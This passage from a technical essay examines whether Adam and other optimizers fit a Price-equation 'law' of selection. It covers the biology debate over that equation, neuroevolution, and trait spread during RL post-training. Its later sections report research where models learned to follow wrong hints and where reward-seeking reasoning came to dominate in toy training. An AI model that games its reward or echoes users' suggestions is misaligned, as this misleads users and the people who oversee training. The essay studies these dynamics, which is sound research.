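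Adam's history differs from a natural population in two ways, though. At the default settings, the gradient average covers roughly the last ten steps and the average of squares roughly the last thousand, so the bias and the metric describe different sets of steps. In natural selection, M and f describe the same individuals. Adam also weights past positions by how recent they are rather than by how well they performed.

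More importantly, a covariance matrix measures the spread of positions, while v measures the size of gradients. In the worked step, both parameters moved by 0.055. If training continued this way, their past positions would be equally spread out, so the covariance matrix of those positions would have equal diagonal entries. Adam's metric has unequal diagonal entries, 0.01 and 0.1.

Frank concedes part of this when he writes that Adam's metric is an inverse combination of the gradient's magnitude and its noise "instead of inverse curvature". Both appear because v averages the squared gradient, and that average equals the square of the gradient's mean plus its variance. On the straight slope U = 10θ, the curvature is zero, so Newton's method cannot invert it, but √v settles at 10 and Adam's metric at η/10.

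Frank's best argument for why good algorithms look alike was that inverse curvature makes a good metric, and this admission means the argument does not carry over to Adam, the most widely used optimizer on his list. Kingma and Ba did relate v to another kind of curvature, since it approximates the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. But the natural gradient would divide by that diagonal, while Adam divides by the square root of v, which they describe as more conservative.

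### Where the fit is loose

The terms add up to 1/(1 − u) times Adam's usual step, which is ten times too long when u = 0.9. For the numbers above, mₜ is 0.55 and 0.055, so Adam without its start-up correction would move each parameter by 0.0055, whereas the sum gives 0.055. Frank says only that the two are proportional. This is the least serious of the discrepancies, since the match becomes exact if Adam's metric includes the factor (1 − u), as his metric for momentum already does.

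The start-up correction, which compensates for averages that begin at zero, is also missing. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the average of squares takes on the order of a thousand steps to settle at the default setting. With a steady gradient, uncorrected steps would be about 6.5 times too long at the tenth step and still 26% too long at the thousandth.

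This too is easy to repair, because the correction multiplies M and C by a number that depends only on the step count (apart from a small adjustment to c). The correction may not matter much in practice. *Adam Simplified* (2025) reports that language models reach the same validation performance with or without it, provided the learning rate follows a proper schedule and the other settings are well chosen. The correction acts as a hidden warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start, which engineers usually schedule anyway. In tests reported in *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce* (2025), the averages' starting values mattered more than the correction, and the differences between variants faded as training went on.

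A deeper problem is that Adam's metric depends on the force. In a population, M describes how the members vary before selection acts, so a steeper fitness slope doesn't change M within that step. In Adam, vₜ includes the square of the current gradient. Suppose √v has been steady at 1 and a gradient of 100 arrives. With s = 0.999, v jumps from 1 to about 11 and √v to 3.3, so Mf is about 30η, whereas a fixed metric would give 100η. On the first step, v is just the current squared gradient, so Mf keeps only the gradient's sign.

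At the usual settings this dependence is weak for gradients of ordinary size, but *AdaShift* (2018) argues that it causes the known cases in which Adam fails to converge to the best solution, because large gradients tend to get small step sizes and small gradients large ones. The paper proposes rescaling each gradient using only older gradients.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, arrives at nearly the same remedy from evolutionary theory. He treats an optimizer as following one small subpopulation within a large asexual population, with the subpopulation's variance as the metric. The simulation has to fix that variance before randomly drawing which subpopulation to follow, so the variance cannot depend on the gradient at the location drawn. His version of Adam therefore uses v from the previous step.

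*ADOPT* (2024) explains that leaving the current gradient out of v fixes the convergence problem in RMSprop (roughly, Adam without momentum) but not in Adam, because Adam's momentum average m also contains the older gradients that went into v. In the law's terms, C depends on β just as M depends on f. ADOPT therefore rescales each gradient before averaging. Its history term would then already be rescaled and would fit most naturally into γ, as in plain momentum.

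I think β is the weakest part of the fit. The derivation gets β from a regression across the members of a population. A network in training has no such population, so the β in the table is just the value that makes the terms add up to a multiple of Adam's step. Frank says that for a single vector, β is the gradient of performance with respect to the bias vector. But if the bias vector is a small shift added to θ, that gradient is the same as the current gradient. In the worked step it would be (1, 0.1), not (4.5, 0.45).

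For momentum, Frank's table assigns the running average to γ, the bias that is independent of performance, but for Adam it assigns the running average to Cβ, the bias that goes with performance. If every entry of v were equal and constant, Adam would become plain momentum with a different learning rate, and nothing in the training run would show which label was right.

Grimmer avoids the question by changing the algorithm. In an evolving population with no fitness gradient, only random drift can move the mean, whereas Adam's history term keeps moving the parameters even when the current gradient is zero. He therefore moves the history into the metric by giving the subpopulation extra variance in the (rescaled) direction of past gradients. Past gradients then amplify the current gradient along that direction but produce no movement by themselves. He found that both this version and ordinary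 Adam with added noise could climb the Rosenbrock function, a narrow curved ridge with two parameters that is a standard test for optimizers, though a much simpler problem than training a network. The two algorithms can behave quite differently. When the gradients in the worked step change sign, Adam keeps moving both parameters forward, while the selection part of Grimmer's step reverses.

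## The objection that the law is only notation

The doubt about where Adam's momentum term belongs is one case of a wider problem. The law Δθ = Mf + b holds for any update Δθ and any matrix M if b is defined as the remainder, Δθ − Mf. It therefore holds whether an optimizer trains the network well, makes it worse at every step, or has a bug in its code.

A critic can accept Frank's whole derivation and still object that it implies nothing about optimizers. Frank would grant part of this, since he says the law is not an empirical hypothesis. He and the critics disagree about whether an equation that cannot be false is worth much. Biologists have argued about the same question for the Price equation since at least 2005. They have given the best available replies to the objection, though several of those replies depend on having a population.

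### One step, many splits

The worked Adam step had f = (1, 0.1) and Δθ = (0.055, 0.055). The table divides this step in three ways, and only the division labelled as Frank's comes from his paper.

| Split | M | Mf | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank's | diag(0.01, 0.1) | (0.01, 0.01) | (0.045, 0.045) |
| No bias | diag(0.055, 0.55) | (0.055, 0.055) | (0, 0) |
| Single learning rate | 0.01·I | (0.01, 0.001) | (0.045, 0.054) |

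Every row adds up to the same step. All three matrices are positive definite, so Frank's requirement for a proper metric doesn't exclude any of them. But each row describes Adam differently. On Frank's split, Adam rescales the gradient and gets most of its movement from history. With no bias, Adam has no momentum, just a metric 5.5 times as large. With a single learning rate, Adam is ordinary gradient descent plus a large bias, which now includes the rescaling that engineers value Adam for.

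A real population leaves less room for this, because its members settle M and f, but a single θ has no members to measure.

### Every improving step fits

Banning the bias term, so that M has to account for the whole step, does little to remove the freedom. *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov, 2024) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, any learning rule that lowers the loss can be written as a positive definite matrix times the negative gradient. The paper calls every rule of this form natural gradient descent, a much wider use of the name than the one in which the matrix comes from Fisher information.

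The core of the proof takes a few lines. Suppose a step gains performance to first order, so that Δθᵀf > 0. Then let

M = ΔθΔθᵀ/(Δθᵀf) + I − ffᵀ/(fᵀf)

Multiplying the first part by f gives Δθ, because Δθᵀf cancels. The rest gives f − f = 0. So Mf = Δθ, with no bias. M is also positive definite. For any vector x, xᵀMx equals (xᵀΔθ)²/(Δθᵀf) plus the squared length of the part of x at right angles to f. Unless x is zero, both could vanish only if x pointed along f and also lay at right angles to Δθ, which is impossible when Δθᵀf > 0. (Shoji and colleagues write their matrix the other way round, so that it turns the step into the gradient. The formula above is theirs with the two vectors swapped.)

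For the worked step, the formula gives a matrix with 0.060 and 1.040 on its diagonal and −0.049 in both other places. The part at right angles to f contributes nothing to the step, so rescaling it leaves the step unchanged. Multiplying that part by 0.01, for example, gives a matrix with 0.050 and 0.060 on the diagonal and +0.049 elsewhere. If these were covariance matrices, the two parameters would vary in opposite directions under the first and together under the second. The problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows. For 1,000 parameters, a symmetric matrix has 500,500 separate entries, but one step supplies only 1,000 equations.

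A step does determine its own angle to the gradient, and this puts a limit on the matrix. Shoji and colleagues measure how unevenly a matrix stretches space by its condition number, the ratio of its strongest stretch to its weakest. If ψ is the angle between the step and the downhill gradient, the smallest condition number that any valid matrix can have is

(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|)

In the worked step, ψ is about 39 degrees, so the smallest possible ratio is about 4.5, while the no-bias matrix in the table has a ratio of 10. Without a bias, some uneven stretching is therefore unavoidable, but it need not be as large as Adam's tenfold difference between the parameters. The formula is a useful measure of how far a rule departs from plain gradient descent, though it contains no information beyond the angle.

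The theorem requires the loss to be lower after some fixed number of steps, but it can rise along the way. Shoji and colleagues therefore replace the loss with its average over that window, which falls at every step. For rules that move in separate steps, the learning rate must also stay below a limit that depends on how sharply the loss curves downward. There is no such limit if the loss is convex (bowl-shaped). For rules with momentum, they add the velocity to the list of parameters, and for random rules they work with the average update.

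When both gradients in the worked step change sign, Adam still moves each parameter by +0.035. Then Δθᵀf = −0.0385, so no positive definite matrix can turn f into Δθ. The theorem can still apply to a run that contains such a step, but only if one changes the loss or enlarges the parameter vector. f is then no longer the gradient that backpropagation computed. With the averaged loss, f is the slope of a quantity that depends on where the run will be several steps later.

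Shoji and colleagues also tried the theorem on feedback alignment, a rule that doesn't follow the true gradient. It trains a network by sending errors backward through fixed random connections instead of the network's own weights, and neuroscientists find it a more plausible model of the brain than backpropagation. When the network learned to classify handwritten digits this way, the average loss fell, and the researchers could compute a matrix relating the rule's updates to those of backpropagation.

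They take their results to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. The theorem also gives Frank's critics their best argument. If every improving rule can be written as a metric times a force, then finding that form in natural selection, Newton's method and gradient descent is weak evidence that the three are related more deeply, because the shared form would follow from the fact that they all improve something.

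### Identities and models in biology

Matthijs van Veelen, of the economics department at the University of Amsterdam, has made a similar objection to the Price equation for two decades. He distinguishes an identity, which holds whatever the numbers are, from a model, which states how fitness depends on an animal's traits and can be proved wrong by observing the animals. He thinks biologists often mistake the identity for a model.

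Frank's 2012 review of the dispute quotes the critics' sharpest remarks. Van Veelen and colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that the way to win is to score one more goal than your opponent. In a 2011 book, Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield likened its results to rabbits out of a magician's hat.

The more technical complaint concerns the regression slopes. In statistics, a slope estimates something real only if the fitted model has roughly the right shape. According to *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, users of the Price equation take the slopes without checking this, and so fit straight lines to curved relations. In *The problem with the price equation* (2020), van Veelen argues that the equation is general, but its terms have a meaningful interpretation only under restrictive assumptions.

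Van Veelen, in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), demonstrates this with artificial data. He set up two populations, each with 2,500 parents at each of eleven values of a genetic score p, from 0 to 1. The expected number of offspring was 1 + p in one population and 1 + p² in the other. He wrote two Price-like equations for each population, one based on a straight-line fit and one that also had a squared term. All four equations held exactly. But for the population with fitness 1 + p², the straight-line equation gave p a linear effect of 0.984, although the true linear effect was zero.

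That 0.984 also depends on how the scores are distributed in the population, so it isn't a stable fact about the organisms. When fitness is 1 + p² and the scores lie symmetrically around their mean, the best-fitting slope is twice the mean. It would be 0.2 in a population centered on p = 0.1 and 1.8 in one centered on p = 0.9. Van Veelen treats this kind of change as a sign that the model is badly specified. In a well-specified model, the quantities treated as constants stay constant when the population changes.

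He applies the same test to Hamilton's rule, by which altruism spreads if rb > c, where r is relatedness, b the benefit to the recipient and c the cost to the altruist. (This b is unrelated to Frank's bias.) Suppose an act costs the altruist 1 offspring, gives its partner 3, and r is 1/2. Then rb − c = 0.5, and altruism spreads. A biologist who ignored partners and regressed fitness on each animal's own behavior would get a slope of 0.5, which also correctly predicts that altruism spreads. But the slope would make altruism look beneficial to the altruist. The no-bias split of the Adam step is misleading in much the same way, because it hides the effect of past gradients inside a coefficient on the current one.

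A reviewer of van Veelen's article points out that most researchers on inclusive fitness instead keep Hamilton's rule as it is and allow the costs and benefits to vary with gene frequency.

The dispute bears on whether kin selection and group selection are the same process. The evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner, in *Price's equation made clear*, credits the equation with largely resolving that debate. Biologists can divide the covariance between trait and fitness into the effects of an animal's own trait and its partners' traits, or into a part between groups and a part within them. The algebra ensures that both divisions give the same total, but not that each set of parts correctly describes how a given population works. *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012) tests the claimed equivalence on a simple model and finds that it fails there, though extra assumptions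 can usually repair results of this kind.

### Does one step determine the next?

Critics have also long complained that the Price equation lacks dynamic sufficiency, a term that goes back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin in 1974. A description is dynamically sufficient if the terms for one step, together with the stated rules, determine the next step.

Two populations from earlier show the difficulty. One has equally common variants at 1, 2 and 3, and the other has them at 1.18 and 2.82. Both have M = 2/3 and f = 1/2. If fitness keeps rising by 1/2 per unit and nothing shrinks, both means rise by 0.333 in the first step and 0.278 in the second. In the third step, the mean of the three-variant population rises by 0.174 and that of the two-variant population by 0.147. At every step, M and f are enough to calculate the change in the mean, but the next M depends on the whole distribution.

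Frank and van Veelen disagree less about dynamic sufficiency than the tone of their exchange suggests. Frank wrote in 1995 that it is a property of the assumptions and information in a particular problem, and that nobody should ascribe it to the equation. Van Veelen and colleagues agreed that an identity can be neither sufficient nor insufficient. Van Veelen has since added that biologists wrongly use "dynamic insufficiency" to describe slopes that change over time, a change he attributes to misspecification. His example of true dynamic insufficiency is a model that predicts every animal's genes in the next generation but not which animals will interact.

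With Frank's split, anyone who knows Adam's settings can recover the average of squared gradients from M, the old gradient average from β, and the current gradient from f. The next step then requires only the next gradient, which the network and the data supply. With the no-bias split, each entry of M mixes the two averages, and no one could separate them.

But the sufficiency comes from Adam's code. In Frank's split, v can be recovered from M because he copied M's form from the algorithm, and the law does not require M to have such a form. This fits his own view that sufficiency comes from what someone adds to the equation.

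### Which defenses work for optimizers

Frank's main defense in 2012 was that rewriting something in an equivalent form can be useful. Statisticians do this when they divide a total variance into components, and the practice is accepted even though the components must add up to the total. He conceded that the Price equation solves no problem that other methods can't solve, but argued that it makes calculations easier and reveals relations that were hard to see before, above all invariances, which show which details don't affect the outcome.

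The general point applies to optimizers as much as to animals, but the appeal to invariance is harder to transfer because the useful invariances in optimization belong to particular metrics. Multiplying the loss by ten hardly changes Adam's steps, and Newton's method takes an equivalent step in stretched coordinates. A law that allows any metric M has neither property. For Frank's defense to work, the law would have to yield a result about training that is hard to derive directly from the update rules.

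Frank also welcomes having more than one way to make the split. The philosopher Samir Okasha prefers the version of the Price equation that leaves fitness out of the transmission term. Frank says it is best to have both versions, and gives the example of very sick animals that never reproduce but whose offspring, if they had any, would differ greatly from them.

Suppose ten animals all have a trait value of 10, but one is sick and fails to reproduce. Its offspring would have had a value of 5. The other nine reproduce equally and pass on the trait unchanged, so the mean stays at 10. In Price's version, selection and transmission are both zero. In Okasha's preferred version, selection contributes +0.5 and transmission −0.5. Price's version is more natural here, though Frank notes that the other is easier to use for mutation that acts regardless of fitness.

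A biologist can choose between these two versions for convenience because both start from the same measured fitnesses and trait values. The choice is much wider for an optimizer, since M can be anything. Convenience is still a fair reason to choose a split, but it isn't evidence that the chosen M resembles a covariance.

Gardner answers the football joke. A child learning the game who asks how to win needs to be told about scoring more goals, because that is the aim of the game. He argues that the Price equation likewise defines selection in a form that holds in every case, whereas a model with special assumptions could only give an example of it.

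This reply works for biology but not for an ordinary training run. Gardner stresses that not every covariance describes selection. One of the two variables has to be a fitness, and there have to be units for selection to act on. A network with one parameter vector has no fitness and no such units.

In *The Price Equation Since Price*, Mann (2025) presents the equation as a definition of selection that works for any material. Price's own examples included a shopper picking out good apples and a chemist taking more solution from the stronger flasks. Mann extends the equation to non-numerical traits, such as color and shape, and argues that selection changes whole distributions as well as averages. The equation can therefore describe a population of anything, but it still requires a population. Frank's law for a single vector keeps only the change in the average and omits changes in the rest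 of the distribution, which Mann thinks biologists have neglected.

Okasha and the philosopher Jun Otsuka take a middle position in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*. They accept that the equation is useful for some purposes, but argue that it differs from a causal model in nature and purpose, and that confusing the two has caused problems. They propose stating a causal model first, then working out when the equation's terms match the causes in the model.

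Of the positions in the dispute, this one transfers best to optimizers, because their causal model already exists as code. Engineers can change one line and see what happens. If someone claims that b is the effect of momentum, they can set u to zero and check whether b vanishes. It does in Frank's split. In the single-learning-rate split, the bias for the second parameter would still be 0.009 with u = 0, because it includes part of Adam's rescaling.

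*The Value of Price* derives the Price equation from axioms and concludes that the equation doesn't explain anything by itself. It compares the equation to Galileo's kinematics, which describes how bodies move but not why. On this view, the equation helps unify evolutionary biology because it gives biologists a common description of what they are trying to explain.

Frank's law could serve engineers and biologists in the same way, as a common format for comparing their processes. But the analogy with Galileo is weaker for engineers, because they wrote Adam's update rule, whereas Galileo described falling bodies before anyone knew the law of gravity. Engineers lack an explanation of the combined effect of many updates, and a format for single updates provides little of that.

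An engineer is almost in the biologist's position when they have only a series of saved parameter vectors from a run whose code and data are private. They would have to infer the update rule from the changes between vectors. Splitting those changes into force, metric and bias might help organize the guesses, but M and b would need some restriction, since otherwise every guess would fit.

### Restrictions that would give the law content

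The splits in the table become rival models as soon as someone commits to holding M and b fixed while f changes. Reverse both gradients and leave Adam's stored averages alone. Adam then moves each parameter by 0.035, and the three splits imply the following steps:

- Frank's: (−0.01, −0.01) + (0.045, 0.045) = (0.035, 0.035)
- No bias: (−0.055, −0.055)
- Single learning rate: (−0.01, −0.001) + (0.045, 0.054) = (0.035, 0.053)

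Only Frank's split gets both parameters right. More generally, if neither M nor b depends on the current gradient, the split is unique. M is then the rate at which the step changes with f, and b is the step that remains when f is zero. Anyone with the code can measure both by altering the gradient and repeating the step. Adam nearly meets the condition that M and b not depend on the current gradient at the usual settings. In the worked example with s = 0.999, a small change in the gradient moves the step by about half a percent less than Frank's M implies, because the gradient also enters v.

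Banning the bias and requiring M to be positive definite amounts to claiming that Δθᵀf > 0. This claim can be false, since Adam violates it when the gradients reverse, but it is fairly weak, as the theorem of Shoji and colleagues shows. Also requiring M to be diagonal makes the claim stronger, because each parameter must then move in the direction of its own gradient. With f = (1, −0.1), a step of (0.05, 0.05) satisfies the weaker requirement but not the stronger one, since the second parameter moves against its gradient.

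Another option is to require M and b to stay the same from step to step. With two parameters, a symmetric M has three separate entries and b has two. Three steps supply six equations for these five unknowns, so the third step could already prove the claim false. This is also true with more parameters. Let d₁ and d₂ be the changes in the gradient from the first step to the second and from the second to the third, and let e₁ and e₂ be the matching changes in the update. A constant M gives e₁ = Md₁ and e₂ = Md₂, and if M is symmetric, d₁ᵀe₂ must equal d₂ᵀe₁. With 1,000 parameters, it would normally take 1,001 steps to determine M and b, but three can be enough to show that no constant, symmetric M fits. If M is diagonal, two steps normally determine M and b, and the third is a test. Adam's M changes from step to step, so for Adam the formula for M would have to stay constant rather than its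 value.

If the restrictions are so tight that M, b and their settings are exactly those in Adam's code, the law only restates the code. A restriction adds something only if it comes from outside the update rule. In biology, for example, a breeder estimates G from the resemblance between relatives before selecting, and then uses it to predict the response. The corresponding claim about a network would be that its M matches a covariance measured separately, for instance across many training runs, and that claim could easily be false.

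## Equivalences between selection and gradient descent that hold under stated conditions

In at least one kind of training, a covariance measured separately does determine the metric. The program makes small random changes to a network's parameters and keeps or rejects each one based on how it affects the loss, without computing a gradient. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* that when the changes are very small, the average result is gradient descent. Frank's law holds for any update, but this theorem's conditions can fail, and simulations can show how soon they do.

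### Training by mutation

The procedure needs only one network. At each step, the program adds an independent random number with mean zero and variance σ² to every parameter. The program keeps the mutated network if the loss has not risen. If the loss has risen by ΔL, the program keeps the mutated network with probability e^(−kΔL) and otherwise restores the old one. A larger k makes the test stricter, and with an infinite k the program rejects every mutation that raises the loss.

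Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to a single parameter, k = 10, and mutations are +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. The program always keeps −0.01, which lowers the loss, and keeps +0.01 with probability e^(−k × 0.01) = e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. The average move is ½(0.905 × 0.01) − ½(0.01) ≈ −0.00048, which is downhill.

Since the mutations average zero, this average move is also the covariance between a mutation and its chance of acceptance. As in the Lande equation, it equals a variance times a slope. The variance of the mutations is 0.0001, and the chance of acceptance falls by about 4.8 per unit of the parameter. For small mutations this slope approaches k/2 times the slope of the loss, which would be 5 here. With many parameters, the theorem says

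Δθ = −(kσ²/2)∇L + noise

where the noise in each parameter has variance σ². If the parameters mutate by different amounts, each gets its own learning rate, kσᵢ²/2. The metric is therefore the covariance matrix of the mutations multiplied by k/2, and someone who knew k and had measured the mutations could predict the average step without having seen one.

The acceptance rule matters too. With an infinite k, the average step becomes

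Δθ = −(σ/√(2π)) ∇L/|∇L| + noise

and the noise variance drops to σ²/2. The average step now has a length of about 0.4σ however steep the loss is, so multiplying the loss by ten changes nothing. With a finite k, it would make the average step ten times as long. Two programs with identical mutations can thus have different metrics, and with an infinite k the metric depends on the force, as Adam's does.

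The theorem also connects to an assumption of Frank's. To define a natural gradient for a network with a single parameter vector, he gave each possible vector a weight proportional to e^(kU). Given enough time, the mutating network visits each θ with exactly this frequency if k is finite. If k is infinite, it may not, because it can get stuck at a local minimum.

### How close the match was

Whitelam and colleagues tested the theorem on small networks that learned to reproduce a sine wave. The smallest had 30 hidden units and 90 parameters. They ran mutation training 1,000 times from the same starting point with infinite k, and compared it with gradient descent using steps of fixed length. Individual runs scattered around the gradient-descent path, but their average followed it closely, apart from some discrepancy in the largest weights.

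For a deeper network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average over 100 runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent produced. This was expected because the proof does not refer to the network's architecture, although how small the mutations must be probably depends on it.

The match was worse with k = 1,000, in a network with 256 hidden units. Single runs looked little like gradient descent. The average of 1,000 runs followed it, but the loss differed during the fast early drop, and smaller mutations reduced this difference. When mutations are large enough, the correspondence fails, and a network may still learn, but not by gradient descent. With even larger mutations, it does not learn in any practical amount of time.

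All of these equivalences hold for averages over runs, and a single training run can differ widely from the average. In a rough calculation from the theorem, with infinite k and 7,489 parameters, the noise in one step is about 150 times as long as the average downhill movement. The downhill movement adds up while the noise partly cancels, so if the gradient kept its direction, the two would become equal after about 23,500 steps, or π times the number of parameters. A network with a billion parameters would need about three billion steps, whereas backpropagation computes the gradient's direction in one step.

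### Why the average step follows the gradient

The result holds for any acceptance rule under which a mutation's chance of survival depends only on how much it changes fitness and increases with that change, provided mutations are equally likely in every direction. For a very small mutation, the change in fitness depends only on how far the mutation moves along the gradient. Each mutation therefore has a mirror image across the gradient that is equally likely to occur and to survive. The sideways parts of the two cancel in the average, so the average step points up the gradient.

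This argument applies to a parent competing with a single mutant offspring. It also applies to a whole population if mutations are so rare that each one either spreads to everyone or dies out before the next appears. With sexual reproduction, it applies even when several mutations spread at once, provided that they don't alter one another's effects and the population never splits into species. In all of these cases, each genome's fitness must stay fixed.

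Natural selection violates all of these conditions to some degree. Genomes are discrete, mutation favors some directions over others, and the fitness of a trait often depends on what other organisms do. For example, when a prey species gets faster, the fitness slope for its predators changes. In machine learning, a program that learns chess by playing against copies of itself is closer to this than a network that learns from a fixed set of examples.

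Even where the conditions hold, the equivalence comes mostly from symmetry. Only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another in this setup, so the average step must follow it. Any search that tests small changes without preferring a direction would give the same result. We therefore can't use the equivalence to determine which optimizer natural selection resembles, because optimizers differ mainly in how they use the gradient.

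In ordinary SGD, the step is proportional to the gradient, but mutation and selection produce this only under some acceptance rules. The noise also differs. If two weights respond to the same feature of the training examples, a minibatch with many instances of that feature moves both weights together, whereas independent mutations move them separately. SGD also takes each step without first computing the loss at the new position. On the narrow ridge in Frank's discussion of Newton's method, gradient ascent with too large a step jumps across the ridge and lands lower on the other side. A program that rejects every harmful mutation would reject that step.

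Defenders of the equivalence can reply that engineers already change step sizes and noise constantly, and that a fluctuating environment could make evolutionary noise correlated too. This is fair if they conclude only that both processes tend to go uphill by small local steps. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether SGD and Adam will produce the same network, because that depends on the differences in step size and noise that the defenders set aside.

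### How fast a behavior spreads

Biologists seldom care about the average value of one gene, and engineers seldom care about one weight. They want to know about traits such as body size, or the probability that a model refuses a request. Let x(θ) be any measurable behavior of a network. When training takes a small step along the gradient of performance, the chain rule gives the rate at which x changes:

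dx/dt = ∇x · ∇U

If the optimizer has a metric M, this becomes ∇xᵀM∇U. Biologists use the same expression for the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness, with the covariance matrix of the genes in place of M. The network has no such covariance, but if many slightly altered copies were scattered around θ with covariance M, the covariance between x and U across them would be close to ∇xᵀM∇U.

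For the same force, the metric can determine whether a behavior becomes more or less common. In the worked Adam step, the force was (1, 0.1) and Frank's metric had 0.01 and 0.1 on its diagonal. Suppose ∇x = (1, −2), so the behavior x increases with the first parameter and decreases twice as fast with the second. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the parameters by (0.01, 0.001) and raises x by 0.008. Adam's metric moves them by (0.01, 0.01) and lowers x by 0.01.

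A network with one weight shows how this could produce a forecast. Let the network choose between acting and not acting, and let it act with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), where w is the weight. The slope of p with respect to w is p(1 − p). If acting earns a reward of 1 and not acting earns nothing, then U = p, and plain gradient descent gives

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p(1 − p) comes from how far the gradient moves the weight, and the other from how far the weight moves the probability. A rare behavior therefore spreads slowly even when the reward always favors it. The rate is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.01, which is roughly 640 times smaller.

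An optimizer that divides the gradient by its magnitude, as Adam roughly does when there is no noise, moves the weight by the same amount at each step. This removes one factor of p(1 − p) and lowers the ratio to about 25. The table also compares how long a behavior takes to reach p = 0.5 from two starting points. These figures are this report's own calculations, not experimental results.

| Rule | Rate of change of p | Rate at p = 0.5 relative to p = 0.01 | Time from p = 0.001 relative to time from p = 0.01 |
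|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | p²(1 − p)² | 638 | 9.4 |
| Normalized gradient, no noise | p(1 − p) | 25 | 1.5 |

If the behavior starts out ten times rarer, it takes about nine times as long to emerge under gradient descent but only 1.5 times as long under the normalized rule. The learning rate cancels out of both ratios. The forecast can be tested because the starting probability and the optimizer are known before the run, and it covers the whole run rather than one step.

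The result changes if the gradients are noisy. A network that samples one action per step receives a reward only when it takes the rewarded action, so at p = 0.01 most gradients are zero and a few are large. The square root of Adam's average of squares is then much larger than the average gradient. By the same kind of calculation, the rate becomes roughly proportional to p^1.5(1 − p), and the ratio between p = 0.5 and p = 0.01 is about 180. A test would have to hold the sampling fixed while comparing SGD with Adam from several starting probabilities. In a large network, other behaviors share the same weights, which could hide the effect.

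The normalized rule also resembles natural selection on two variants, because rarity slows a trait's spread in the same way under both. If a variant at frequency p has a small fitness advantage s, the Price equation gives its rate of increase as sp(1 − p). Halving s therefore halves the speed of natural selection, but halving the reward leaves the normalized optimizer's speed unchanged.

### A population of answers

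A language model has a single parameter vector, but it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats prompt-answer pairs as the population. This removes the main obstacle to applying Price's equation to a network, because the pairs have real frequencies that a training step changes.

The training they study is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to give answers like the rewarded ones. Let s be an answer's score for some trait, such as agreeing with the user, and let ω be its fitness, the factor by which the step multiplies its probability. For the average trait level T, the Price equation is then

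ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

If the score depends only on the text, Δs is zero and the second term disappears. For example, an answer that flatters the user gets the same score for flattery whichever version of the model wrote it. The second term can matter when researchers measure a trait from the network's internal activity, because training may change how the network represents the trait.

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if it spreads or declines in this way without being a target of the reward. They first trained a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, which let them calculate everything exactly. The reward depended on an answer's hidden quality. A trait more common among good answers spread, and one more common among bad answers declined, although neither trait affected the reward.

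Another experiment used a language model with half a billion parameters, trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a hint suggesting an answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Training with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, had almost no such effect. The total change given by the Price equation was within 0.033 of the measured change.

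The questions had four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time, and following a hint that is right half the time would earn more reward. The reward was not defined in terms of agreement, but in those runs agreeing was itself a useful strategy, not just a harmless side effect of answering correctly.

Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a two-billion-parameter model while it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. They trained only the layers after the one they were measuring, which kept Δs at zero. Across three runs, the Price estimates of the change at each step correlated with the measured changes at 0.98, with a fitted slope of 1.02.

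Computing ω requires the updated model, so these numbers are not a forecast. Suppose 10% of answers show a trait before a step, and the step makes those answers 20% more likely as a group. The covariance is then 0.02, so the trait level must rise to 12%. The two sides of the equation must be equal apart from sampling error, so the correlation of 0.98 shows that the sampling method works well. Soubki and colleagues call the equation an accounting tool and say that forecasting would need further assumptions about how the model and its traits evolve.

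Their feature experiment comes closer to a prediction, because the result could have turned out otherwise. Before training, they measured how strongly each feature correlated with reward. Features with a positive correlation generally became more active, features with a negative one generally became less active, and features with almost none stayed near their initial activity. However, the initial correlation predicted only the direction of change, and the features stopped changing after three to five updates even though the model kept getting better at the problems.

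Forecasting the size of the change would require calculating ω from the old model. The covariance between trait and reward would be enough if each answer's probability grew in proportion to its reward. But answers share parameters, so reinforcing one answer also changes the probability of others that the model never sampled. The metric affects how much those other probabilities change, so a formula for ω would have to account for it.

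### Which traits win

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The researchers verified the framework across several training pipelines and models.

*Physics of RL*, a blog post, uses a toy model to study when training favors reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will be rewarded, over behaviors that earn reward without such reasoning. It hypothesizes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Training reinforces a trick only in the environment where it works, but it can reinforce reasoning about the reward in every environment. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are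 diverse enough. The boundary of the region where it dominates is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot of starting probability against diversity, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires multiplying diversity by about the same factor.

Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* also covers starting probabilities and describes "rich-get-richer dynamics". The one-weight network has these dynamics too. Doubling p from 0.01 to 0.02 makes the behavior spread almost four times as fast under plain gradient descent and about twice as fast under the normalized rule. If large networks behave similarly, a model's tendencies before reinforcement learning could strongly affect what it learns, and the choice of optimizer would affect how strongly.

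### Evolution in arguments about AI risk

People who worry about advanced AI often compare training to human evolution. Natural selection favored genes that left more copies, yet it produced people who want food, sex and friendship, and who use contraception. Similarly, training a model to achieve a goal might produce a model that achieves it in training but pursues a different goal.

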